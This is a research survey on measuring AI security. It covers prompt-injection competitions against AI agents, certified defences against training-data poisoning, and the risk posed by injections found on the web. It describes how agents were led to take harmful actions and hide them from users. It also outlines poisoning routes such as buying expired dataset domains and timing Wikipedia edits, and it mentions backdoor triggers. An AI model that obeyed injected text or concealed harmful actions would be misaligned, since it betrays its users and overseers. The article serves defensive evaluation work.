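*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a second competition, which covered only attacks through content. The competition had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, some with agents that write software or operate a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled one fixed part of one outside source, such as an email. Participants could read the whole earlier conversation between user and agent, and they knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. The agent then had one turn, in which it could call several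 tools.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final message, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. Every score had to exceed 7 out of 10, so a theft that the agent openly reported to its user counted as a failed attack.

This choice of criterion affects the comparison between models. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), a 17-fold difference. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases it also passed the second judge. Opus passed the second judge in only 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. Counting every harmful action, whether or not the agent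 hides it, therefore reduces the difference between the models from 17-fold to about eightfold.

An attack success rate also depends on its denominator. Dziemian and colleagues let participants try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The higher figure partly measures how well participants recognised a promising reply before submitting it. The lower figure, which the researchers use, could be slightly too low because nobody judged the chats that participants didn't submit.

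### Uneven effort

An attack success rate from a competition also depends on which participants attacked which models. To stop participants from picking models by reputation, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different random set of names for the models and listed the models alphabetically by those names. Participants could still switch between models freely. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers showed no clear relation to the success rate. This supports the broad ranking of the models, although the number of attackers does not measure their skill or effort.

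A few participants had a large influence on the success rate. The most versatile attack template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and all 63 of its recorded successes came from one person. When someone finds and reuses such a template, the success rate rises even though the models have not changed.

The published intervals do not account for the dependence between attempts. For agents that use ordinary tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about the width one would expect from 90,000 independent attempts. But these attempts came from a few hundred people who reused their own ideas, so the real uncertainty is much larger. The interval also does not cover the possibility that a different crowd would have found better attacks.

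Each attack was also judged after only one run. Dziemian and colleagues later repeated some of the successful attacks on the models those attacks had fooled, and many failed. The researchers recommend running each attack several times.

The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because real attackers would know less about the conversation. This is true of attackers' knowledge but not of their skill or persistence. The rates average over all attempts, including those by beginners, and a skilled attacker who keeps trying can do much better. However, the organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the rates exclude some of the protection that users may have. The rates also don't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks in practice.

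### One model, six rates

Claude Opus 4.5 took part in several of these tests, and its published results range from 0.5% to 63%.

| What the tester counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts in the second competition | 0.5% |
| Successes among 2,679 attacks that had each worked on some model | 2.5% |
| Success of one strong attack in Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| Success within 10 tries in that benchmark | 33.6% |
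| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 tries in the benchmark | 63% |

These figures don't contradict one another. A company choosing between models could use the second row, since every model faced nearly the same attacks. On that test the most vulnerable model, Qwen3 VL 235B, failed 53% of the time. The fifth row is more useful for deciding which tasks are unsafe to give to an agent. Its figure depends on how many people tried and for how long, so it would probably have risen if the competition had continued.

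Newer models do better on newer tests. Gray Swan planned to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting results on a benchmark it had developed with Gray Swan and the UK and US government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, reports that this benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. On Claude Opus 5, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 tries, compared with 5.5% on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security reports that the best result for another company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, and that the three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 20.0% to 43.9%.

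The difference between 2.0% and 16.5% is probably too large to be due to chance. However, the attacks form a fixed set, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks designed for Opus 5. Gray Swan also gives AI companies the competition attacks on their own models to help them train defences, while holding back part of the data for later tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kinds of attack used in the competitions.

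Readers can compare the security of companies' models only if the companies publish comparable figures. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 gave results for prompt injection but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts or between different kinds of agent. Google's report on Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. Readers cannot calculate the chance of a successful attack from a relative improvement, because a rate that has halved could now be 20% or 0.2%.

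## What proofs establish and what experiments must supply

When every attack in a test fails, a better attack may still exist. A mathematical proof can rule out all attacks within stated limits, even those not yet invented, but only for systems that someone can analyse. *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (Laskov and Kloft, 2009) proposes combining proofs with experiments. The analyst specifies the learning system and the attacker's constraints, computes the optimal attack and derives an upper bound on the damage it can do. Experiments then test how close real attacks come to that bound.

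### An intrusion detector with a provable limit

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) applies this method to a simple detector of unusual web traffic. The detector represents each request as a point in a high-dimensional space. It computes the centre of its training points and raises an alarm when a new request lies further than a distance r from that centre. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector also learns from the requests it accepts, which moves the centre.

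Suppose a request that would break into the server lies just outside the accepted region. The attacker can first send harmless requests that pull the centre towards it. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best place for each harmless request is the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request. They measure progress by D, the distance the centre has moved in that direction divided by r. A malicious request that starts half a radius outside the boundary gets through once D reaches 0.5.

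The table gives the limits on D after i attack requests, where n is the number of requests the detector starts with. The last column uses n = 1,000.

| Situation | Limit on D | Attack requests needed to reach D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector remembers every past request | ln(1 + i/n) | About 6,400 |
| The detector replaces old data with new | i/n | 2,000 |
| As above, but the attacker supplies only a share ν of new requests | ν/(1 − ν), on average | No number is enough unless ν is above two thirds |

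Each attack request moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, and each normal request pulls it back by D/n on average. The last limit arises because these effects cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D. From then on, the centre moves no further, however long the attack lasts.

This proof assumes that normal requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution around the original centre, and that the detector continues to accept all of them. In practice, a detector whose centre has moved will reject some normal requests, which then no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that stops the learning when the false-alarm rate exceeds α. They prove that the average D then stays below (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

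The formulas do not give the distance between real attacks and the boundary, so the researchers measured it with 2,950 recorded requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the most distant exploit, the 15.2% falls to about 14.8% if the safeguard tolerates false alarms on 0.5% of normal requests. In a simulation of this exploit, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, so the proof was almost exact for this exploit, the only one they simulated in this way. An attacker who could use any of the 20 would choose the one that requires only 5.5%.

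Kloft and Laskov had to rely on experiments for one version of the detector, which makes room for each new request by dropping the most similar old one. They could not derive the best sequence of attack requests, so they computed the best next request numerically and simulated the result. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack requests, although one might expect this rule to hamper the attacker. On real traffic it moved about half as fast as i/n, which they attribute to the approximations needed to build real requests at the computed points.

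### A limit for every algorithm

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit for practically every learning problem and every algorithm, whatever its computing power and however many examples it has. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε on all data distributions unless the malicious share of the training examples is below

ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, this is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%.

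Their proof constructs two situations that no algorithm can tell apart. Suppose A and B are two rare kinds of message. In the first situation, A is spam and makes up 5% of all spam, while B is legitimate and makes up 5% of legitimate mail. In the second, A and B are swapped. In the first situation, the attacker submits B labelled as spam and A labelled as legitimate. With a malicious share β, A then makes up (1 − β) × 5% of the messages labelled as spam, and B makes up β. In the second situation, the attacker does the reverse. When β = (1 − β) × 5%, the two training sets have the same distribution, so the algorithm can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5% of the mail. More data does not help because it has the same mixture.

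Kearns and Li also show that a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible will have an error rate below ε if the malicious share is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough, though finding this rule may take impractically long. For 5% error, the largest tolerable share is therefore between 1.25% and 4.8%. Random labelling errors do much less damage. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when such errors affect any fixed share of the examples below one half.

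This theory bounds the average error on inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution, and Kearns and Li point out that a learned rule may "ignore" extremely unlikely examples. A classifier with a proven error rate below 5% may still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly raises the average error. The bound is therefore consistent with the experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which poisoning 0.00016% of the training text was enough to create a backdoor.

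Other theorists let the attacker see one ordinary test input and then choose the poison to get that input misclassified. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that the best achievable error is proportional to ηd, where η is the share of the data the attacker controls and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. This result assumes that some available rule fits the clean data perfectly. Without that assumption, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that the unavoidable extra error is proportional to √(dη), and that only a randomized learner can achieve it. For η = 0.1% and d = 100, ignoring constant factors, the two formulas give errors of 10% and 32%, compared with about 0.1% for an attack on average accuracy. Neither result covers an input with a trigger, because the test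 input still comes from the ordinary distribution.

### Certificates from voting

To protect a particular answer, developers need a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change that answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by dividing the training data into k parts and training a separate model on each. The models vote, and the most common answer wins. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

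Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 of them vote that an image shows a car while 15 vote for a truck. Each vote that moves from car to truck reduces the lead of 20 by two. After nine changed votes, the result is 26 to 24 and the answer is still "car". After ten it is 25 to 25, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. Ten inserted examples therefore provably cannot change the answer if ties go to the car, and nine cannot if ties go to the truck. In general, the certified number is

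⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the rival − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, since the altered version may belong to a different part.

The proof holds whatever the inserted examples contain and however the attacker chose them, and developers don't need clean data to use it. If the vote is 35 to 15 on data that may already contain poison, the answer would be the same after removing any nine or fewer examples. If the attacker inserted at most nine, removing them would leave the clean data, so the poison did not change this answer. The same reasoning applies to an input with an unknown trigger. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, the remaining assumption is that the trigger would not fool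 models trained on clean data.

The table gives the combined models' accuracy without an attack, and how many insertions or deletions an attacker can make while the models still provably classify at least half of the test images correctly.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
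| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 models trained on about 1,000 images and was right only 56% of the time. Nine images are 0.018% of the full training set, and this protection greatly reduces accuracy, since ordinary models exceed 94%.

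Results are much better against a weaker attacker who can change labels but not images, because every model can then safely learn from all the images without their labels. Using this approach with 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified that the predictions for half of the test images would stay the same if the attacker changed up to 392 labels. These certificates don't hold if the attacker can also add images.

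### Certified text generation

A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and changing one of them can change all the later ones. Many different answers may also be acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. An output is stable if the attacker cannot change any token, and valid if the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

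Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. Ten choose "mix", six choose "wash", four choose "wipe" and none choose a harmful fourth token. An attacker can change the winner by switching three votes from "mix" to "wash". To make the harmful token win outright, the attacker must switch six votes to it, five from "mix" and one from "wash", which leaves the other tokens with 5, 5 and 4 votes. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this smallest redistribution of votes.

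The largest experiment, reported in February 2026, used 500 copies of a model with a billion parameters, each fine-tuned on its own 100 examples of tool use, 50,000 in total. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid tool call. The maximum is 250, so the copies must have voted almost unanimously on those requests. They chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, and the certificates apply to wrong choices as well as correct ones.

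This protection requires much more computation. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could restore the original speed, but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

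Longer answers are harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on human judgements of which answers are better. The table shows how often nine changes to the data provably could not alter the first token. The last column uses *Run-Off Election* (2023), a method in which the models vote again between the two leading answers.

| Model | Simple voting | With a run-off |
|---|---|---|
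| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% |

Even with the run-off, the provably stable beginning of an answer averaged about eight tokens when the attacker changed one example and about one token when the attacker changed nine. Certificates against a particular harmful answer covered more text, averaging 20 to 25 tokens for one change and 8 to 9 for nine. When the attacker had to use the same poisoned data against 100 prompts at once, these certificates covered at least 21 tokens for nine changes. The other figures are for an attacker who can choose new poison for each prompt, so they measure the danger to a single answer and overstate the danger from attacks on many answers.

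### A bracket around the true value

For any given answer, there is some smallest number m of changed training examples that would alter it. A certificate for ρ changes proves that m is greater than ρ. A successful attack with a changes proves that m is at most a. Together they give

ρ < m ≤ a

In the vote of 35 to 15, suppose that ties go to the car and that a tester changes the answer by inserting 80 images. Then m is between 11, the lower bound from the proof, and 80, the upper bound from the attack.

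The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. On CIFAR-10, at least 50% of images provably withstand nine changes, and the accuracy without an attack is 70.2%. The accuracy under the worst attack with nine changes is therefore known to be between 50% and 70.2% before anyone runs an attack. Each successful attack lowers the upper bound and a better proof raises the lower bound, but a failed attack changes neither.

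A wide gap may mean that the proof is too pessimistic, that the attack is too weak, or both. For example, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger sentence would make the models mention a chosen topic, such as a company. The attack succeeded 1.3% to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% of the time on the groups of 20, depending on the model, the topic and how randomly the model chose its words. The certificates covered only nine changed examples, whereas the attack poisoned thousands. The voting system may be far more secure than the proof can show, but the researchers did not adapt the attack to the voting, so a better attack might need far fewer examples. Each of the 20 models also had only 250 training steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so part of the improvement may come from shorter training. Training a single model for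 250 steps on one part of the data would help to check this.

Testers can lower the upper end by designing an attack for the voting system. Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part according to the sum of its pixel values, so an attacker can choose the part by slightly changing a few pixels. An adaptive attacker would direct the poison to the models whose votes are easiest to change.

Proving a stronger guarantee requires knowledge of the models. The voting proof assumes that one inserted example gives the attacker complete control of one model's vote. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which studies a related method with randomly chosen training subsets, proves that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. Some algorithm would be as fragile as the proof allows, but the one developers use may be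 less fragile.

A tester can investigate this by searching for the most damaging single example for each part, retraining that model and checking whether its vote changes. If 11 such examples change 11 votes from "car" to "truck", the attack matches the certificate of ten and closes the gap. If hardly any votes change, the assumption is probably too pessimistic, though the search may have missed more damaging examples. Such a result cannot raise the certificate, but theorists can use it to see where a more specific proof might succeed. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes this approach and derives limits from the steps of the training algorithm, without splitting the data.

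In some simple systems, theorists can close the gap without experiments. *FCert* (2024) certifies classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples, using features from an existing large model. It proves that if T is the largest number of poisoned examples the certificate covers, an attack with T + 1 can change the answer or force a tie. The bounds for the intrusion detector were also close, at 14.8% and 16% of the traffic, because Kloft and Laskov had derived the optimal attack and could simulate it.

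### Disagreement about what proofs are worth

Kloft and Laskov argue that security "cannot be established experimentally", because it concerns events that might happen, and experiments measure what happens on average. Many later researchers share this view. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes an arms race in which developers build defences against known attacks and attackers find ways around them, as when adapted poison defeated the filters. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends proofs about small changes to inputs, calls certification "a resolution to the cat-and-mouse game". A new attack cannot invalidate a certificate if its assumptions hold. The paper also regards resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and disputes that certified models must be less accurate.

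Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object that users may read too much into a certificate. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most frequent answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

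(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this distance is 0.64. Developers estimate the probabilities from a sample, so they use cautious bounds on them, and the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence.

A certified answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would receive a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, and the certified distance is then the distance back to a different answer. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search. They conclude that a user can rely only on the absence of a certificate. This is too strong for a user with good reason to trust the starting input and the attacker's assumed limits, but it applies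 to a user who receives an input from a stranger.

A certificate covers only the attacks in its threat model. One that guarantees robustness to input changes applies to a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't rule out tampering with the training data. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that poisons the training data to shrink the finished model's certified distances. The theorem still holds, but developers who know only how the method performs on clean data will expect more protection than they get.

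Proofs therefore leave two jobs to experiments. The first is to check whether the proofs' assumptions hold in practice. This may require measuring how much data an attacker can supply or how normal traffic changes, or testing whether a simplified theory, such as the one behind the power law of poisoning damage, describes real language models. Even the voting certificate assumes that training on the same data always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi had to sort the training images and fix the random seeds to achieve this, and a tester can check the result by training twice. The second job is to provide evidence about systems that no useful proof covers, including the largest language models trained in the ordinary way. Experiments are the only evidence available for these systems.

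### How each depends on the other

Experimenters need theory to know when to stop searching. If the smallest successful attack found so far needs 80 changes, experiments alone cannot show whether another month of work would reduce that to 70 or to 11. A certificate that no attack with 75 or fewer changes can succeed would make most of that work pointless. Theory can also supply the attack, as it did for the intrusion detector. The simulation would have been much less informative with an attack that merely seemed strong.

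The robustness that theorists can certify depends on how well models learn from small amounts of data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n examples for a task, the best defence can withstand a number of poisoned examples roughly proportional to N/n in a training set of N. If this is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and larger certificates will have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

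The two voting experiments with 50,000 training examples are consistent with this. The CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch on 1,000 images each, reached only 56% accuracy, and allowed a certificate for nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker's models were all copies of one pretrained language model and needed only 100 examples each, so the researchers could train 500 of them and certify about 28 times as many changes. The tasks are too different for the comparison to test the conjecture. The comparison also leaves out the pretraining data that made Ghitu and Wicker's models so efficient, and their certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples. A backdoor planted during pretraining could be present in every copy and win the vote unanimously, so the security of the whole system still depends on pretraining data that only experiments have examined so far.

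## From attack success to an estimate of risk

Proofs and attack success rates both describe what happens if an attacker tries. Suppose that 2% of prompt injections succeed against a company's email agent. To estimate how much money it will lose, the company also needs to know how many attackers will try, how long they can continue before someone stops them, and what they can do once they succeed.

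### A formula with invented numbers

Suppose attackers run λ campaigns a year against the agent. Each campaign succeeds with probability P, and each success costs the company L on average. The expected loss per year is

R = λ × P × L

P differs from the attack success rate because a campaign can include many tries. Let s be the chance that one try succeeds, and d the chance that a failed try gets the attacker detected and shut out. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

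P = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If s is 2%, P is 17% when d is 10% and 67% when d is 1%. Detecting failed attempts can therefore matter as much as resisting attacks. The formula assumes a constant s, so it underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from failures.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each range is a 95% interval, and the last column shows the yearly loss when only that input varies.

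| Input | Best guess | Range | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year (λ) | 20 | 1 to 400 | $8,500 to $3.4 million |
| Loss per success (L) | $50,000 | $5,000 to $500,000 | $17,000 to $1.7 million |
| Success per try (s) | 2% | 1% to 4% | $92,000 to $294,000 |
| Detection per failed try (d) | 10% | 5% to 20% | $93,000 to $290,000 |

The best guesses give a loss of about $170,000 a year. If the inputs are independent and their uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the squared logarithms of the range factors add up. λ could be 20 times higher or lower and L ten times, while s and d each change P by a factor of about 1.8. The combined factor is

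exp(√((ln 20)² + (ln 10)² + 2(ln 1.8)²)) ≈ 48

so the loss could be anywhere from about $3,500 to $8 million. The number of campaigns accounts for 60% of the sum under the root, the loss per success for 35%, and s and d for about 2% each. If a laboratory measured s perfectly, the factor would fall only from 48 to 46. Multiplying best guesses also understates the risk, because the high possibilities outweigh the low ones. Averaged over the whole range, the expected loss is about $1.2 million.

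These shares depend on the invented ranges, and s can be far more uncertain before anyone has run a strong attack. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against about 1% of static attacks and over 95% of adaptive ones. With d at 10%, using the adaptive figure for s instead of the static one raises P from 9% to more than 99%. A company that has run only a weak test therefore learns a lot from a strong one, but gains little by then measuring s more precisely.

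The number of campaigns also depends on s. An attacker who pays c for each try and gains G from a success profits on average if s × G exceeds c. If a try costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time, any prize above $50 is worth pursuing. A defence that cuts s to 0.2% raises this threshold to $500, so some attackers will give up and the expected loss will fall by more than P does. Lowering c has the opposite effect.

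### The price of poisoning a dataset

An attacker's costs are easiest to measure when the attack requires a purchase. Many image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and developers download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domain names in these lists have expired. Whoever buys one of these domains can send any image to developers who download the collection later. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different images at the same address.

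"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" ranks the expired domains for sale in ten datasets by the number of images per dollar. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M for $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05%.

To test whether this control could do harm, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of the collection. Because an attacker can't change the captions, the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, put a chosen image into the attacker's class 60% of the time. When the goal was instead to make a filter flag a chosen image as explicit, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

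Buying one expired domain can affect many developers. The researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and recorded the requests for images. They counted a download only if a visitor requested at least 90% of the collection's images on those domains. By this count, developers downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month, and CC-3M, an older and smaller collection, at least 29 times.

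The researchers also searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, which could be signs that somebody had already carried out this attack. In CC-3M they found one such domain, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, and none looked malicious. The attack had been cheap and possible for years, yet apparently nobody had used it. A low price is therefore weak evidence of a high λ, since an attacker also needs something to gain.

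Curators can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. The download program then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers' warning, six of the ten collections adopted their recommended checks, and the researchers added support for such checks to the most popular download program. But three large collections released later had no hashes. Two older face collections had hashes, but nearly all download programs ignored them.

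Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed since the dataset's release. A strict check would discard all of them, about 45% of the collection, to prevent an attack that nobody had yet observed.

Another attack requires little more than good timing. Many developers train on public snapshots of Wikipedia, whose editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. The snapshot program reads articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can change an article just before the program reaches it, and the snapshot keeps the change even after an editor removes it from the live article. Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia and recommended reading the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to undo malicious ones.

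### Human effort and the number of tries

For test-time attacks, researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 contest that reveals a weakness in this measure. Teams altered phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and tried to get them past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Submission times are only a rough guide to hours worked, but the winners may well have saved queries by working longer.

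Researchers rarely report such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

The resources an attacker needs also depend on the attacker's goal. Biggio and colleagues report that a working group at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar compared two cases. Someone who wants to get one particular film past a copyright filter needs the resources that an attack typically takes. Someone who wants to post any explicit picture can use whichever one gets through most easily, so a low percentile of the resources needed across pictures is more informative than the average. If the service bans accounts that send many similar inputs, the attacker's main expense may be fake accounts.

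Facebook's spam detection, another of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, limits an attacker's attempts in several ways. Its first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the neural networks in the last layers. The result that a spammer sees combines several layers and is delayed, so the spammer can't easily tell which change worked. A tester who gives an attacker thousands of immediate answers from one of those neural networks measures the success rate against that network alone, not against all the layers a spammer has to get past.

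### How often attackers try

Laboratory tests give no information about λ, so researchers have begun to search for attacks on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After excluding tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection, it found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

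Two more sources, which index computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt AI programs, usually by making them produce nonsense, and about 4,100 were meant to keep them from reusing personal or copyrighted content. Only 13 were attempts to steal secrets or a model's hidden instructions.

An agent that opened 1,000 random pages from this crawl every day would encounter an injection about once every four months. It would encounter an injection aimed at stealing data less than once in 300 years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can place text where a particular agent will read it. They can also send it by email, which web crawls don't cover.

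The count of injections is also uncertain. Khodayari and colleagues, quoted in trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), call it a lower bound because their search could miss disguised injections and those in other languages. But the count could also be too high, because about half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page, and the researchers accepted every match there as genuine.

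They also estimated how often these injections work by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text obeyed the injections most often, at a rate of 8%. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These figures estimate s for the crude injections now on the web, and a skilled attacker could succeed much more often.

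Google ran a similar search on several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but Google gave no absolute count, so the increase may amount to few pages. Most injections looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners, and few used the advanced methods that researchers have published. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to rise, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

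Later reports fit this forecast. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to target AI agents.

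The sender may also be a well-known company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud used prompts to ask agents for local data and operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. Such cases show that attempts occur, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many attempts go unnoticed.

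Neither of the two web searches measured how much victims lost to successful injections. But a company can partly determine L through the permissions it gives an agent. If the agent can't pay more than $500 a day without a person's approval, an attacker who controls it for a day can't take more than $500 through payments. Losses from stolen data are harder to limit and to estimate in dollars.

### Observed attackers and future ones

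Researchers disagree about whether tests should imitate the attackers that companies actually face. Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom work in industry, think they should. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They then examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that phishers have known for decades.

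They argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that developers won't build a defence against an attack that is unlikely to occur. So a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because most attackers are like this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a detector's gradients, and the paper considers most defences against gradient attacks to need a lot of resources for what they achieve.

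However, the phishing pages are weak evidence about stronger attacks. The company selected pages on which its detector was uncertain, but an attack that maximises the loss makes a classifier confident in its wrong answer, so pages altered in this way would have passed the detector without entering the sample. When Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

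The opposing view is that future attackers may do more than past ones have. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports getting past seven of nine newly published defences, argues that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. On this view, gradients let a tester quickly find weaknesses that others can find more slowly. But a slower search needs more tries, so the argument is weaker for systems that detect and block repeated attempts.

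Much of the dispute arises because the two sides want to estimate different inputs. Researchers can estimate λ only by observing real attackers, who are partly responding to current defences. Phishers use old tricks because they still work, and a company that blocks those tricks gives phishers a reason to change. Last year's λ and s may then be poor guides to next year's.

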